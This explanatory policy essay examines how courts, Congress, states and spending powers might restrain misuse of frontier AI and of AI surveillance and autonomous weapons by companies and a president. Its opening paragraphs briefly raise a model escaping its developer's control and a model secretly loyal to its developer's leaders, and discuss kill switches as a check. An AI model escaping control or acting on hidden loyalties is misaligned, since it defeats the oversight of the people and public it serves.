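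Anthropic's draft offers better protection from the president, because the government would have to persuade a judge, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic, which had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June, would benefit from this. But the judge could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. A model that was secretly loyal to Anthropic's own leaders might meet none of these conditions. A better law would combine the SAFE AI Act's tests of internal models with the requirement in Anthropic's draft that the government convince a judge, and would let the judge block models with secret loyalties.

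Some members of Congress also want companies to keep a "kill switch" that can stop their systems, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). This would help if a company lost control of its system, but not if the company's leaders misused it, because they would hold the switch.

### How companies and presidents can undo state laws

A company that dislikes one of these laws can challenge it in court, lobby against it, or ask a higher authority to override it. The federal government has been doing all three on the industry's behalf. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal rules would implicitly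 override laws like Colorado's AI Act. Alan Butler's group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to do this, Broadband Breakfast reports. None of these measures is a statute, and judges may well reject them, but a state that has to defend its law for years may weaken it before the courts rule.

Political pressure can stop a state bill quickly. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. A committee of the state's House of Representatives approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that HB 286 was an "unfixable bill", and that it then failed in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, won a Republican primary for the state Senate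 in June with 69.5% of the vote, and Keith reports that he plans to reintroduce the bill.

Federal preemption would last longer because it would take an act of Congress to reverse. Section 9(b) of the July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which make up most of what the state laws contain. On 19 November Trahan changed this to floor preemption, in which the federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). For example, if the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a state could still require a report within three.

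The change makes it much harder for one president and one Congress to remove every limit on AI companies at once. It also leaves room for legal disputes, because it is not always obvious which of two laws is more protective. A state might require auditors to look for secret loyalties but ask for fewer audits than the federal law, and a company could argue in court that the lower audit requirement invalidates the entire state law.

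### Surveillance and the secrecy exemption

Rules for companies do not prevent a government from misusing a system it has legally bought. The United States has tried for decades to control surveillance by its agencies, and its experience shows how a determined government evades such controls.

In 1978 Congress required the government to get approval from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some Americans' international calls without that approval, and government lawyers advised that this was legal. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2005. Congress responded in 2008 with a law that let the agency collect foreigners' communications, including their calls with Americans, without a warrant for each person. The law also protected telephone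 companies from lawsuits over their help with the programme. Lawyers and journalists challenged the new law, but in 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed the case because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their calls, which only the government knew.

The president had ignored the law, Congress had then rewritten it, and the people affected could not get a court to hear them. Rules for AI surveillance could address the last problem by requiring the system to keep a log that an independent judge can read, so that nobody has to prove in advance that an agency was watching them. Congress could also stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed a bill to do this in April 2024, by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended.

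The EU AI Act is stricter about live facial recognition. Police may use it in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack, and they first need permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can begin at once but must ask within 24 hours, and if refused, they must stop and delete the data. These rules would make it hard for police to identify everyone at a protest. But the Act exempts systems used only for national security, so a government that wanted to watch protesters could call them a threat to the state and give the job to its security service. National courts and human rights law might still restrain it.

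National security exemptions are hard to avoid altogether, since an agency cannot publish its methods for catching spies. But they can easily defeat a ban. In 2003, after a public outcry, Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. Congress made an exception for some tools used in foreign intelligence, and parts of the research moved to a unit at the NSA. A better exemption would keep a programme's details from the public but let a judge with a security clearance see them and stop the programme.

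### Who may command the machines

Limits on the army would do the most to stop a president who plans a coup. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the army to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress has authorised it. The main authorisation is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops against a rebellion or to enforce federal law when ordinary methods fail. In an 1827 case about an earlier law on calling out the militia, the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether such an emergency exists. A president could therefore send robot soldiers against protesters by declaring an emergency, and a court might hesitate to question that decision.

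A legislature could close this route by forbidding the use of autonomous weapons inside the country, with no exception that the president can invoke alone. This would restrict the army less than a general ban on autonomous weapons, which the major powers have little intention of accepting.

The drafters of the American Constitution worried about standing armies, and barred Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. Soldiers need pay, so a president who lost the support of Congress would eventually lose his army. Robots weaken this check because, once bought, they need only electricity and spare parts. Congress might restore it by requiring military robots to stop working unless someone outside the executive renews their authorisation every few months. The Pentagon would reasonably object that an enemy could steal or block the renewal codes. Disabling the robots only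 on American soil would hamper American forces less in a war abroad, although the army might have trouble making this restriction reliable.

Legislatures can also use their control over spending to require AI systems to follow the law. Congress could refuse to pay for any AI agent that makes arrests, chooses tax audits or brings prosecutions unless an independent body has approved it. A president could still find the money elsewhere, as Trump did in 2019 when he declared a national emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. Courts disagreed about whether this was legal, and construction continued during the litigation.

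### The position in December 2026

Federal rules for American frontier developers are still mostly voluntary. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP reports that the accord relied largely on voluntary measures but left open the possibility of regulation, and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. A company that misses the deadline would not break any law, but it might lose the favour of a president who has shown that he can suspend a model or blacklist a supplier. This informal system gives the executive power over companies without limiting the executive itself.

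Congress has not yet passed a general law. The FRONTIER Act may have lost Republican support when Trahan revised it, since Obernolte, who wrote the original with her, has not signed on to the new version. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three congressional proposals with a Republican sponsor. All three would leave stronger state laws in force, but AP found no agreement in Congress as a whole on whether federal rules should override state laws.

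The November elections changed the prospects for federal AI legislation, but Democrats will still have too few votes to pass a law that Trump opposes. When the new Congress meets in January, they will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need the support of four Republican senators. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both chambers, which means up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate if every member votes. Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety rules, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

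A limit on the president's own use of AI would be the hardest to enact, because he would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. The federal proposals that AP describes as leading all apply to companies, and include safety standards, continuous outside evaluation and compulsory incident reports. The annual defence bill may offer a way to limit the military's use of AI as well, since presidents are reluctant to block money for the armed forces. When Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, both chambers overrode him within ten days.

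Congressional committees can investigate without the president's signature. From January, Democratic chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to examine federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools, as well as AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. The administration can resist a subpoena in court for months or years, but committees can also question contractors and former officials, who may know what an agency has instructed its systems to do.
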